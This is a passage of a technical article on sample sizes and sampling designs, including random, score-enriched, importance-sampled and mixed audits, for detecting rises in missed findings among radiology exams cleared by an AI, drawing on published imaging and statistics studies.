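Even studies with tens of thousands of exams leave considerable doubt about the rate of missed findings. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, AI compared 25,104 radiographs from two hospitals with the radiologists' reports and flagged 5,289 discrepancies. An outside radiologist judged 47 of these to be clinically relevant missed findings, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, or 1.4 per 1,000 radiographs. With so few events, a Poisson interval around that rate runs from 1.0 to 1.9 per 1,000, nearly the whole range between the imaginary service's baseline and its doubled rate. The study counted only findings that radiologists had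 missed and the AI had noticed, so it doesn't estimate the miss rate on AI-cleared exams.

A wrong baseline can cause false alarms or hide a real increase. Suppose the service assumes a baseline of 1 miss per 1,000 exams, re-reads 9,100 exams and raises an alarm if it finds at least 15 misses. If the true rate has always been 1.4 per 1,000, the false-alarm rate is about 30% instead of 5%. If the true baseline is 0.5 per 1,000 and the rate doubles to 1, the audit will detect the increase less than 5% of the time.

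The alternative is to estimate the baseline by re-reading a random sample in an earlier period and then compare the two periods. Both counts now vary by chance, and the formula becomes

n = [z_α × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For the imaginary service this gives about 18,500 re-reads in each period, or 37,000 altogether, compared with 8,000 by the corresponding formula for a known baseline. An exact test would need somewhat more again. The service can reuse the first sample in later comparisons, so it pays for the baseline only once, as long as the patients, the threshold and the definition of a miss stay the same.

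### A hundred re-reads a month

A department might more realistically ask its radiologists to re-read 100 cleared exams a month. At the baseline rate, 90% of such samples contain no miss. If the rate doubles, 82% still contain none (0.998^100), so a month without a miss is almost no evidence that the rate has stayed the same.

Finding a single miss isn't much more informative. If the service raised the alarm at the first miss, it would do so in about 10% of ordinary months, twice the permitted rate, and would still detect only 18% of doublings of the miss rate. If it waited for two misses, it would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would detect under 2% of doublings. Combining months helps, provided that the service accounts for checking the results repeatedly, but at this pace it would take more than seven years to re-read 9,100 exams.

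Re-reading a fixed percentage of exams can be just as misleading. The English lung screening provider re-reads 5% of its negative scans, which for the imaginary service would be 500 exams a month. To keep false alarms below 5%, the service would have to find three misses before raising an alarm, and it would then detect a doubling of the miss rate from a month's sample only 8% of the time.

Small samples can still detect a large rise in the miss rate. If radiologists re-read 100 exams in a month and raise an alarm at two misses, they have an 80% chance of detecting a jump to 30 misses per 1,000. At the rate of 77 per 1,000 found in Copenhagen, they would expect to find about eight misses in 100 exams.

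## How sampling by algorithm score reduces the number of re-reads

Most re-reads in a random audit are of exams that the AI scored as clearly normal. If the score is at all accurate, misses are more common just below the clearing threshold than near zero, so concentrating re-reads there should find more of them. An enriched audit does this and then corrects for the uneven sampling. If the tenth of cleared exams with the highest scores contains 60% of the misses, the imaginary service can detect a doubling in misses with about 6,500 re-reads instead of 9,100. If that tenth contains 90%, about 3,300 are enough.

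### From score bands to a miss rate

The service sorts its cleared exams into bands by score, decides what fraction of each band to re-read, and picks those exams at random within the band. It then weights each miss by the number of exams that one re-read exam represents, so if radiologists re-read one exam in five from a band, each miss in that band counts as five.

The table shows an invented month with three bands.

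| Score band | Cleared exams | Re-read | Each miss counts as | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 600 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Lowest | 6,000 | 600 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,700 | | 4 | 11 |

The estimate is 11 misses among 10,000 exams, or 1.1 per 1,000. Because the sample contains so many high-scoring exams, dividing the 4 misses by the 1,700 re-reads would overstate the rate at 2.4 per 1,000 and make it appear to have more than doubled.

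This correction is called inverse-probability weighting. A miss with a one-in-five chance of selection adds 5 to the total if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1. The same holds for any chance of selection above zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many audits. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

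As a formula, with N_h cleared exams in band h, n_h of them re-read, x_h misses found and N cleared exams altogether, the stratified estimator is

estimated miss rate = Σ (N_h / N) × (x_h / n_h)

If p_h is the true miss rate in band h, the variance of the estimate is

variance = Σ (N_h / N)² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

When misses are rare, the variance of the estimated number of misses is roughly the number expected in each band times the number that each miss found there counts as, summed over the bands. If the three bands really have 6, 3 and 1 misses in an average month, the variance is 6 × 2 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 37, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 6. A random audit of 1,700 exams would have a standard deviation of nearly 8, and matching the enriched audit would take about 2,700 random re-reads. But an estimate of 11 with a standard deviation of 6 is still too imprecise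 to distinguish 10 misses from 20.

### How many exams to re-read in each band

The best way to divide re-reads among the score bands, known since the 1930s, is to make the number in each band proportional to the band's size times the standard deviation within it. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives this rule and credits it to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Because each exam either is a miss or isn't, the standard deviation is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the miss rate in band h. This is close to √p_h when misses are rare, so a band with four times the miss rate should have about twice the sampling rate.

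Suppose the service uses two bands, and the top tenth of scores contains 60% of the misses. At baseline, the top band has 6 misses per 1,000 exams and the lower band has 0.44, a ratio of 13.5. The square root of 13.5 is about 3.7, so radiologists should re-read exams in the top band at 3.7 times the rate of those in the lower band. Because the lower band has nine times as many exams, it still gets 71% of the re-reads.

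It's tempting to favour the top band more strongly. If it contains 60% of the misses, why not give it 60% of the re-reads? Let f be the fraction of cleared exams in the top band, s its share of the misses, and a its share of the re-reads. With an overall miss rate of p and n re-reads, the variance formula becomes

variance ≈ (p / n) × [fs / a + (1 − f)(1 − s) / (1 − a)]

A random audit has a variance of about p / n, so the expression in square brackets is the size of the enriched audit relative to a random audit of equal precision. Setting a equal to s turns it into f + (1 − f), which is 1, so dividing the re-reads in proportion to the misses saves no re-reads. Giving the top band 90% of the re-reads would require about 33,400 re-reads, compared with 9,100 for random sampling.

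Moderate departures from the optimal division, though, add few re-reads. The service needs about 6,500 re-reads if it gives the top band the ideal 29% of them, and about 6,800 if it gives that band 20% or 40%. This helps because nobody knows s in advance. A service that had re-read 10,000 random exams and found 6 of its 10 misses in the top tenth could only estimate, with 95% confidence, that s was between 26% and 88%.

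### The best possible saving with two bands

The expression in square brackets is smallest when the two bands get re-reads in the ratio √(fs) to √((1 − f)(1 − s)), which is Neyman's rule again. Substituting that ratio gives the smallest possible enriched audit as a fraction of the random one:

(√(fs) + √((1 − f)(1 − s)))²

The table applies this to the imaginary service, with the top tenth of scores as the upper band.

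| Share of misses in the top tenth | Sample relative to random | Re-reads needed | Share of re-reads in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (score is useless) | 100% | 9,100 | 10% |
| 30% | 93% | 8,500 | 18% |
| 60% | 71% | 6,500 | 29% |
| 80% | 50% | 4,600 | 40% |
| 90% | 36% | 3,300 | 50% |

The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which can be checked with Poisson counts for each band. With 60% of the misses in the top tenth, the service could re-read 1,880 exams there and 4,620 below it, and raise the alarm when the estimated miss rate reached 1.59 per 1,000. This would give a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a power of 81% if misses doubled in both bands. With 90% of the misses in the top tenth, 3,300 re-reads are slightly too few, giving 5.1% false alarms and 79% power.

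Although the score puts most misses in the top tenth of the exams, the misses outside that band limit the savings. Even if the service knew the top band's miss rate exactly without re-reading anything there, it would still need about 3,300 re-reads in the lower band to match the precision of the random audit, because the other 40% of misses are spread over nine tenths of the exams. Finding a miss in the lower band still takes many re-reads, and each one found represents many exams in the estimate. Re-reading only the top band would take about 1,500 exams, enough to expect 9 misses at baseline, but the audit would not measure misses with low scores, which the next section covers.

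The ideal design also calls for 1,880 exams from the top tenth, but the imaginary service has only 1,000 of these in one month. If it wants an answer from a single month, it can re-read all 1,000, but it then needs about 7,200 from the lower band to reach the same precision. That brings the total to 8,200 and removes most of the saving. With 90% of the misses in the top band, the one-month total is about 5,500 instead of 3,300. To get the full saving, the service has to spread the audit over two months of cleared exams and wait longer for the result.

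In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) used a two-band estimate of this kind to measure how often a language model wrongly called two questions duplicates, among 8.5 billion pairs of questions from the website Quora. Running the model on every pair would have taken too much computing. The top band, 12.8 million pairs of similar questions where they expected most errors to be, was small enough to check in full. They counted all the errors in that band and added a weighted-up count from a random sample of the rest.

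They avoided a purely random sample because it could easily contain no errors. If a model errs on one pair in a million, a random sample of a million pairs will contain no errors 37% of the time.

### Importance sampling: a separate chance for every exam

Bands are convenient, but the service could instead give each exam its own chance of selection, calculated from its score, and count each miss as 1 divided by that chance. This method, called importance sampling, uses score differences within a band, which the two-band design does not use.

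The square-root rule also applies to choosing which cleared exams to re-read. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result from Sawade and colleagues that, among items a classifier calls negative, the best selection probability is proportional to the square root of the probability that the item is actually positive. A cleared exam with a 4% probability of containing a miss should therefore be twice as likely to be re-read as one with a 1% probability.

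An AI score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of abnormal exams, so that 12% of exams scoring 12 on a scale from 0 to 100 are abnormal. Most scores are not calibrated, so Poms and colleagues alternate between calibrating and sampling. Their algorithm starts with 10 labels, the equivalent of re-reads, and roughly doubles the batch size each time. After each batch, it refits the curve that converts scores to probabilities, requiring only that the curve never goes down as the score goes up, and uses the new probabilities to choose the next batch.

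Poms and colleagues tested their method on photographs, with classifiers that each look for one of 1,000 categories. They estimated the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged items that are truly positive, and matched competing approaches with up to ten times fewer labels. Auditors of cleared exams shouldn't expect as large a reduction, because the F1 score also depends on flagged items, where positives are plentiful, and cleared exams include no flagged items. The method also samples only from the highest-scoring items at first and widens the range gradually. This can undercount positives with low scores, but Poms and colleagues accept the bias because the gain in the estimate's precision far outweighed it in their tests.

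In *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), Marchant and Rubinstein had already developed a more general version that doesn't exclude any relevant item. They derived the best selection probabilities for a wide range of accuracy measures and updated them as labels came in.

Their tests used seven datasets, including card fraud, insurance claims and databases in which the same product appears under different names. The most imbalanced dataset had more than 3,000 negatives for each positive. They repeated each test 1,000 times with simulated labelling. After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest or tied for the lowest error in estimating F1 on all but one dataset. For one of the product databases, random sampling had an average squared error at least ten times that of the methods that favoured likely positives. But random sampling was competitive when the classes were more balanced, and updating the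 classifier's probabilities added little when they were already accurate.

Recalculating the list of exams after every batch would be awkward in a hospital, where it is easier to give re-readers a single list. A fixed design is simpler but depends more on the initial guess. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) tested designs for measuring an image classifier's accuracy on a range of tasks. The savings ranged from about tenfold on some tasks to none on others. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling, because inaccurate predictions led it to label too many images from the wrong groups. With calibrated predictions from a stronger model, it consistently did at least as well as random sampling.

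### What the monitoring experiments found

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) ran the closest test of an audit like the imaginary service's, in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They consider a deployed classifier that makes few errors, with a fixed number of labels that must all be ordered at once. Their method divides the cases into groups (strata) and gives each group labels in proportion to its size. Within each group, it is more likely to pick cases with higher scores, and it uses weights to correct for this.

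They compared this combination with random sampling, stratification alone, importance sampling alone and two designs that adapt as labels arrive. Relative efficiency is the average squared error of random sampling divided by that of the other design. A value of 9 means random sampling would need about nine times as many labels for the same precision, and a value below 1 means the design did worse than random sampling.

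| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified only | Importance only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company data (not public) | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits, images) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer (cell measurements) | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (pen strokes) | 3.8% | 40 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 18.8% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
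| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The largest gains were on the two datasets with the fewest errors, which is encouraging for an audit of rare misses. On MNIST, most of the gain came from importance sampling by score. Stratifying by predicted digit, with labels divided in proportion to stratum size, did not help by itself, but adding it to importance sampling raised the efficiency from 7.84 to 8.97. On the breast cancer data, the score predicted errors poorly, so importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, but adding stratification made up for the loss.

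The MNIST results also roughly support the square-root rule. The 8.97 comes from sampling in proportion to the fourth root of the score, which here measures the classifier's uncertainty. With the square root, the combined method reached 14.36, better than the 10.31 from the adaptive version of importance sampling, which is based on Marchant and Rubinstein's method.

Importance sampling alone did better than the combined method on Digits with 80 labels. It also did slightly better on CIFAR10 with 750 labels (1.62 against 1.59) and on the company data with 2,500 (4.86 against 4.53), but these two differences are well within the margin of error. For the credit data, the 1.42 in the table is the best result from the eight sample sizes Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried. At four of the eight, the combined method did slightly worse than random sampling.

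They also prove that the combination beats importance sampling alone if fixing the number of labels in each stratum gains more precision than is lost by no longer sending extra labels to the strata with the most errors. If a radiology service used score bands as strata, allocating labels in proportion to size would undo most of the enrichment. In the two-band example, the audit would be only 0.3% more precise than a random one. Hospitals or X-ray machines would be better strata, with the score used to choose which exams to re-read within each. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro chose proportional division because Neyman's rule requires the error rate in each stratum, which a service can learn only by labelling many cases.

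A ninefold gain may not carry over to cleared exams. In the two-band formula, a gain that large requires a score that puts about 97% of the misses in the top 3% of exams. Scores for handwritten digits can come close to this because a classifier's errors are mostly on badly written digits that it classified with low confidence. The clearing AI has already passed its most doubtful exams to radiologists, so the audit has to find misses among exams that the AI classified as normal, where the score probably separates misses from normal exams less well. None of the six datasets had an equivalent referral step, and none contained medical images. The breast cancer set consists of measurements of cell nuclei, with 285 test cases and about seven errors.

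### Using the scores of exams that nobody re-reads

So far the scores have only decided which exams to re-read. They can also contribute to the estimate itself. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the service predicts the probability of a miss for every cleared exam and uses the re-reads to correct the average prediction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator, which for an audit would be

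estimated miss rate = λ × (average prediction over the unread exams) + average of (miss − λ × prediction) over the re-read exams

Here "miss" is 1 if the re-reader finds a missed finding and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much weight the predictions get. When λ is 0, the estimate is the same as in an ordinary random audit. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are wrong, because the second term removes their average error. With a well-chosen λ, the variance is no higher than it would be without the predictions.

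When misses are rare, however, the predictions barely reduce the variance. With many unread exams and the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between predictions and misses. Suppose the service correctly predicts the miss rate in each of its two bands, the top tenth of scores and the rest. If the top tenth contains 60% of the misses, the squared correlation is 0.3%, which saves about 25 of the 9,100 re-reads. If it contains 90%, the squared correlation is 0.7%, which saves about 65.

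A better score would not increase the saving much. The saving can't exceed the highest probability of a miss that the score correctly assigns to any cleared exam. If the most suspicious cleared exams have only a 5% chance of containing a miss, prediction-powered inference saves less than 5% of re-reads. It would save more if a second algorithm could find a group of exams in which, say, half contained a miss, but a service with such an algorithm should send those exams to a radiologist.

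*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives sample-size formulas for such studies, which reduce to the classical formulas when the predictions are uninformative. In an audit of cleared exams, the predictions are nearly uninformative. The paper also warns that treating predictions as observations, without the correction, raises the false-alarm rate.

### When one miss counts as 450

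An enriched audit that re-reads too few low-scoring exams can be worse than a random one. Suppose the imaginary service has 100,000 cleared exams from ten months and time for 1,200 re-reads. It re-reads 1,000 of the 10,000 exams with the highest scores and 200 of the other 90,000. Each miss found among the high-scoring exams then counts as 10 misses, and each one found among the rest counts as 450.

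At the baseline rate, the service expects about 100 misses in total. If 60 are in the top band and 40 in the lower, the re-readers will find about 6 of the 60 and, 91% of the time, none of the 40. The estimate is then around 60, well below the true total. The other 9% of the time, they find at least one low-score miss, and the estimate is 510 or more. These outcomes average out to 100, so the estimate is unbiased, but a typical audit's result is far from that average.

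The standard deviation of the estimate is 136 misses, compared with 91 for a random audit of the same size and 77 for the best division of the 1,200 re-reads. An alarm set at an estimate of 200 misses, twice the baseline, would be nearly useless. A single low-score miss would always trigger it. The false-alarm rate would be about 8.5%, and it would detect a doubling only about 18% of the time.

The usual margin of error does not reveal the problem, because it is calculated from the misses that the re-readers found. If they find none in the lower band, that band adds nothing to the calculated margin. For example, if they find 5 misses in the top band and none in the lower band, the standard 95% interval runs from 6 to 94 and excludes the true total of 100. In this example, intervals calculated this way contain the true total only about 59% of the time. By the rule of three, finding no misses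 in a sample of 200 from the lower band is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5% there, or about 1,350 misses.

Statisticians call this undercoverage, and it can also occur with more elaborate methods. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses machine-learning predictions to choose which data points to label and adapts as the labels arrive. It reports severe undercoverage on one of its datasets and attributes this to the difficulty of handling rare events with a limited number of labels.

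The remedy is to limit how much any one miss can count. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing the favoured sampling with random sampling so that the labels can be reused for other measures, and the mixture also limits how much each miss counts. If half of the re-reads are a random sample of all cleared exams, no miss can count for more than twice what it would in a fully random audit of the same size. For the 1,200 re-reads, 600 would be chosen at random from all 100,000 exams and 600 more from the top band. A low-score miss would then count as 167 instead of 450, and the standard deviation would fall from 136 to 87, slightly lower than in a fully random audit.

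## Rises in misses that score-based sampling overlooks

Of the audits that use the score, a top-score-only audit needs the fewest re-reads. It covers only the cleared exams just below the clearing threshold, whereas an enriched audit favours these exams but gives every other cleared exam some chance of selection. At the imaginary service, a top-score-only audit needs about 1,500 re-reads to detect a doubling of misses, against 9,100 for a random audit. But if the additional misses all have low scores, the top-score-only audit will not detect them.

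### Why re-reading only the top scores is attractive

The figure of 1,500 assumes that the top tenth of scores contains 60% of the misses. The sample would then contain an average of 9 misses at baseline, as in the random audit, so the alarm threshold stays at 15 misses.

An audit of only the top score band needs f/s times as many re-reads as a random audit, where f is the band's share of the cleared exams and s is its share of the misses. If the top-scoring tenth of cleared exams contains 30% of the misses, the audit needs about 3,000 re-reads, and if it contains 90%, about 1,000.

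The design is also well suited to detecting one plausible kind of AI deterioration. If the AI's scores for abnormal exams drift down slightly, exams that would have scored just above the threshold score just below it. The AI then clears them, and they fall in the band that radiologists re-read.

However, the audit cannot estimate the overall miss rate. Suppose re-readers find 9 misses in 1,500 top-band exams. That rate of 6 per 1,000 within the band adds 0.6 per 1,000 to the overall rate, but the other nine tenths of the exams could add nothing or a great deal. Weighting cannot correct for this because those exams have no chance of selection.

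### Confidently wrong misses

Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner, and the AI gives near-zero scores to some exams from it that show plainly visible tumours. Misses rise from 10 to 20 a month, but the 10 extra misses are all among the nine tenths of exams with the lowest scores.

The miss rate in the top band is still 6 per 1,000, so the top-score-only audit raises an alarm about 4% of the time, as often as it would if misses had not increased. If the new scanner also lowered the scores of misses that used to be in the top band, the re-readers would find fewer misses than before, and the AI would seem to have improved. Even if 3 of the 10 additional misses have top scores, the audit detects the doubling only 39% of the time.

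A random audit still detects the doubling 80% of the time, because the scores have no effect on which exams it selects.

An unfamiliar disease could have the same effect as the new scanner. The product that Schalekamp and colleagues tested scores only ten abnormalities. A disease that resembles none of them, such as a tumour in the shoulder blade, might leave all ten scores low even if it is obvious to a radiologist. The product also does not use earlier radiographs, so a change since last year's image cannot by itself raise the score.

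### Where real misses fall on the score scale

Little evidence exists on how the scores of real misses are distributed, and most of it comes from breast screening in Norway. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, ran a commercial AI on 99,489 screening examinations that two radiologists had already read. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. The published counts show which cancers it would have cleared at different thresholds, although it cleared no examinations in the study.

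The table separates cancers that the radiologists found at screening from interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years after screening. "Highest cleared score" means 7 in the first row and 9 in the second.

| Scores cleared | Cleared exams | Share with the highest cleared score | Screen-detected cancers cleared | Of these, with the highest cleared score | Interval cancers cleared | Of these, with the highest cleared score |
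|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 70,447 | 11% | 21 | 4 (19%) | 64 | 7 (11%) |
| 1 to 9 | 89,083 | 11% | 71 | 29 (41%) | 108 | 24 (22%) |

A useless score would put 11% of the cancers in the top 11% of exams. The actual score puts 41% of the screen-detected cancers there with the looser threshold and only 19% with the stricter one. Both shares are well below the 60% assumed for the imaginary service. If they applied to that service, an enriched audit would need about 8,000 re-reads at 41% or 9,000 at 19%, instead of 6,500. A stricter threshold seems to leave fewer cancers just below it, so the services with the rarest misses may gain least from enrichment.

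The stricter threshold's result is uncertain because it rests on 21 cancers, and the true share could be from 5% to 42%. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, used the same software and reported similar figures, with 7 of 26 screen-detected cancers for the stricter threshold and 28 of 69 for the looser one. Both studies include examinations from Stavanger in overlapping years, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

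A larger dataset could narrow this down. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained 1.8% of the screen-detected cancers. If cancer was as common in that dataset as in the sample Bergan and colleagues used, 1.8% is more than 100 cancers.

Many of these cancers would not count as misses in an audit, which looks for abnormalities visible on the image. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, radiologists reviewed 24 screen-detected cancers with scores of 1 to 7, knowing that each woman had cancer. They judged only five visible enough to count as AI errors. Interval cancers are an even poorer guide to what an audit would find. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* includes 19 with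 scores of 1 to 7, and reviewers classified the screening images for 12 of them as truly negative.

There is evidence that AI software can miss large tumours on chest radiographs. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, the software missed 34 lung cancers, 22 of them visible on the radiograph. About 14 of the 22 were masses more than 30 mm across. Radiologists use the word "nodule" only for smaller growths, so the software may not have been built to find these masses. Their scores can't be inferred from their size, but these were hardly borderline images.

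All these figures come from algorithms in fairly ordinary use. They don't show how scores change after a hospital installs a new scanner or a new disease arrives, so a rise in which every additional miss has a low score remains hypothetical. But the Norwegian data show that a substantial share of cancers can have low scores even when nothing has gone wrong.

### A guaranteed sample of low-score exams

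A mixed audit samples heavily near the threshold and also includes a guaranteed random sample of low-score exams, called the floor. Auditors can test these two score bands separately.

At baseline, the lower nine tenths of scores contain 4 misses among 9,000 exams. If all 10 additional misses fall there, the number rises to 14. Detecting this rise 80% of the time takes about 4,300 re-reads in the lower band, with an alarm triggered when they find five misses. Adding the 1,500 re-reads in the top band brings the total to about 5,800.

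But the service now has two chances of a false alarm, and the combined rate is about 9% instead of 5%. To bring it back to 5%, both tests need higher alarm thresholds and larger samples. One solution is to re-read 1,880 exams in the top band, with an alarm at 19 misses, and 5,090 in the lower band, with an alarm at six, for a total of about 7,000.

The table compares the designs, assuming that 60% of misses are normally in the top tenth. The enriched audit uses the best division of re-reads from the previous section.

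| Design | Re-reads | Alarm if nothing has changed | Alarm if misses double at every score | Alarm if all additional misses have low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9,100 | 4% | 80% | 80% |
| Top-score-only | 1,500 | 4% | 80% | 4% |
| Enriched | 6,500 | 5% | 81% | 77% |
| Mixed, two corrected tests | 7,000 | 5% | 86% | 81% |

The enriched audit detects the low-score rise well because it still re-reads 4,620 low-score exams. It is more likely to miss the rise when the service trusts the score more. If the service believes that 90% of misses are in the top tenth of scores, the best design has only 3,300 re-reads, half of them in the lower band, and would detect the rise only about 65% of the time. A floor on low-score re-reads protects against this because its size does not depend on the service's confidence in the score. Testing the bands separately also shows which band the additional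 misses are in, which an overall estimate does not.

To choose the floor, the service must decide how large a hidden rise it could tolerate. The next table covers only the lower band, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The normal total across all scores is 10 misses a month.

| Low-score re-reads | Alarm at | Additional low-score misses a month detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 miss | 140 |
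| 800 | 2 misses | 30 |
| 1,800 | 3 misses | 17 |
| 3,050 | 4 misses | 12 |
| 4,300 | 5 misses | 10 |

A minimum sample of 100 exams from the lower score band would reliably detect a rise only if wrong reports went from 10 a month to about 150. With 800 exams, the service would detect a rise to 40. A sample of 800 might be acceptable if managers think a sudden, large failure is the main danger in the lower band. It would be too small if they want the same protection there as everywhere else, and the Norwegian data contain no evidence that low-score misses deserve less.

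### When the scores shift

A software update or a new scanner can change the scores of all exams, so score bands from before and after the change are not comparable. If the service defines its top band by a fixed score, the band may shrink from 1,000 exams a month to 300. If the service always takes the highest-scoring tenth of exams, the band stays the same size but contains different exams.

The weighted estimate of the overall miss rate stays valid after either change, provided the service calculates the weights from the current number of exams in each band. The separate tests are less reliable because each depends on a baseline for its own band. Suppose the service still has 10 misses a month, but the top tenth now contains 3 of them instead of 6. The lower band then has 7 misses instead of 4, and its corrected test raises an alarm 21% of the time even though the overall rate is the same.

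If the total also doubles, to 20, the top band again has 6 misses, so an audit of only that band cannot detect the increase.

After a known change, the service should rely on the overall estimate until it has re-read enough exams to set new baselines for the bands. It can also track how many cleared exams fall between fixed scores, which requires no re-reading and would reveal a general shift in scores. This would not reveal a few more missed findings in exams with low scores, because 10 more abnormal exams among 9,000 low-scoring ones barely change the distribution.

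### Checking with a second algorithm

A signal other than the AI's score might reveal some low-score misses. Radiology departments have already tested one such signal, disagreement between an AI and a written report.

*Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)* (Wismüller, Stockmaster and Vosoughi, 2022) describes AQUARIUS, which looks for missed findings by comparing AI results with radiologists' reports. An AI that detects bleeding inside the skull analyzed 1,936 consecutive head CT scans, and language software extracted the diagnosis from each radiologist's report. The AI marked 381 scans as positive, and for 29 of these the language software found no bleed in the report. Six of the 29 reports did mention a bleed, which the software had missed. A neuroradiologist reviewed the other 23 scans and found six bleeds that the radiologists had not reported, about one for every four scans reviewed.

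The yield was much lower in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, which confirmed 35 misses among 5,289 discrepancies from 25,104 radiographs, or one miss for every 151 discrepancies. The first reviewer still finished in under five hours, at about three seconds per case, because most discrepancies were obviously false. Of the 35 misses, 25 were lung nodules. The software could flag only a short list of findings, so a missed abnormality outside that list could not trigger a review.

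In both studies, the AI checked radiologists' reports. On a cleared exam, the AI has produced the report itself, and running it again would give the same answer, so the service would need a second algorithm, preferably from another developer. Oxipit sells both ChestLink and the double-reading software used in the chest study. A hospital that clears exams with ChestLink should find out how much the two products have in common before it relies on the double-reading software to check those exams.

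In these studies, no one re-read the exams on which the AI agreed with the radiologist, so the studies, like the top-score-only audit, cannot measure how many findings both missed. In the head CT study, the AI rated 1,555 scans as negative. If someone had re-read 300 of these at random and found no missed bleeds, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 15 among the 1,555, more than twice as many as the study found.

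A second algorithm helps more if it misses fewer findings itself. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products on the same 3,902 head CT scans from a Stockholm hospital. Aidoc missed 17 of the 176 known bleeds. The other two products, whose vendors asked to remain anonymous, missed 64 and 68.

Suppose a hospital had cleared exams with the weakest of the three products and used Aidoc as the check. At most 17 of the weakest product's 68 misses could also be Aidoc misses, so Aidoc must have detected at least 51 of them. Aidoc had 39 false positives, so re-readers would have had to open at most 107 of the 3,689 scans that the weakest product labeled negative.

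A weaker product is less promising as a check on Aidoc. The published totals do not show how many of Aidoc's 17 misses the weaker products detected. But of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist overlooked, each weaker product detected only three, while Aidoc detected 17. A service with a good clearing algorithm probably needs an equally good one to check it. Järlevi and colleagues did not re-examine the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products classified as negative, so these figures exclude any bleeds that all of them missed.

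### Uncertainty in an ensemble

A hospital could train several models, called an ensemble, to check its commercial AI instead of buying a second product. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to detect bleeding on head CT scans and compared their answers with those of a commercial AI. This method does not require access to the commercial product's inner workings.

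On 2,919 scans, the commercial AI missed 532 bleeds and correctly called 1,544 scans negative. At least one of the five models flagged 415 of the misses (78%), but also 697 of the correct negatives (45%). All five models missed the other 117 bleeds too. When the AI and all five models were wrong on the same scan, it usually showed either a very faint bleed or features that closely resembled bleeding.

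If disagreement were equally informative at the imaginary service, an enriched audit that sorted exams into two bands by disagreement would need about 8,000 re-reads, a saving of only 12%. The commercial AI missed 40% of the bleeds in this test, which is far too many for an AI that clears exams alone. The ensemble might therefore be worse at finding the rarer misses of a better algorithm.

Disagreement by all five models is a more selective signal. Fang and colleagues calculated that if radiologists reviewed every negative result that all five models contradicted, and 5% of patients had bleeds, they would do roughly three or four unnecessary reviews for every miss corrected. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) warn that when disease is rare, such false alarms often outweigh the gain in accuracy.

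Three false alarms per miss may interrupt a radiologist too often during a shift, but an audit can tolerate many more. In a random audit at the imaginary service, radiologists re-read 1,000 exams for every miss they find. The number of false alarms per miss would rise as misses became rarer, yet the disputed exams could still be a useful group to sample heavily.

Even with an excellent second signal, radiologists must re-read many randomly chosen exams. If a second algorithm flagged only 2% of the cleared exams and these contained half of all misses, an enriched audit would still need about 5,800 re-reads by the two-band formula, most of them among the unflagged exams.

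### Scanners and patient groups

A service that suspects a particular scanner can re-read a random sample of that scanner's exams, so the chance of finding a miss does not depend on its AI score. Suppose a new scanner produces a tenth of the cleared exams, 1,000 a month, and all 10 additional misses come from it. The scanner's miss rate then rises from 1 to 11 per 1,000. About 270 random re-reads from that scanner would detect the rise 80% of the time if the alarm is set at two misses.

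The service saves many re-reads because it has guessed correctly where the problem is. If any one of ten equally busy scanners could fail, the service has to test all of them and set a stricter alarm threshold for each to avoid false alarms. It then needs about 500 re-reads per scanner, or 5,000 altogether, with an alarm when any scanner reaches four misses. If the miss rate doubled evenly across all the scanners, these ten tests would detect the rise only about 17% of the time, so the service would also need to test the overall rate.

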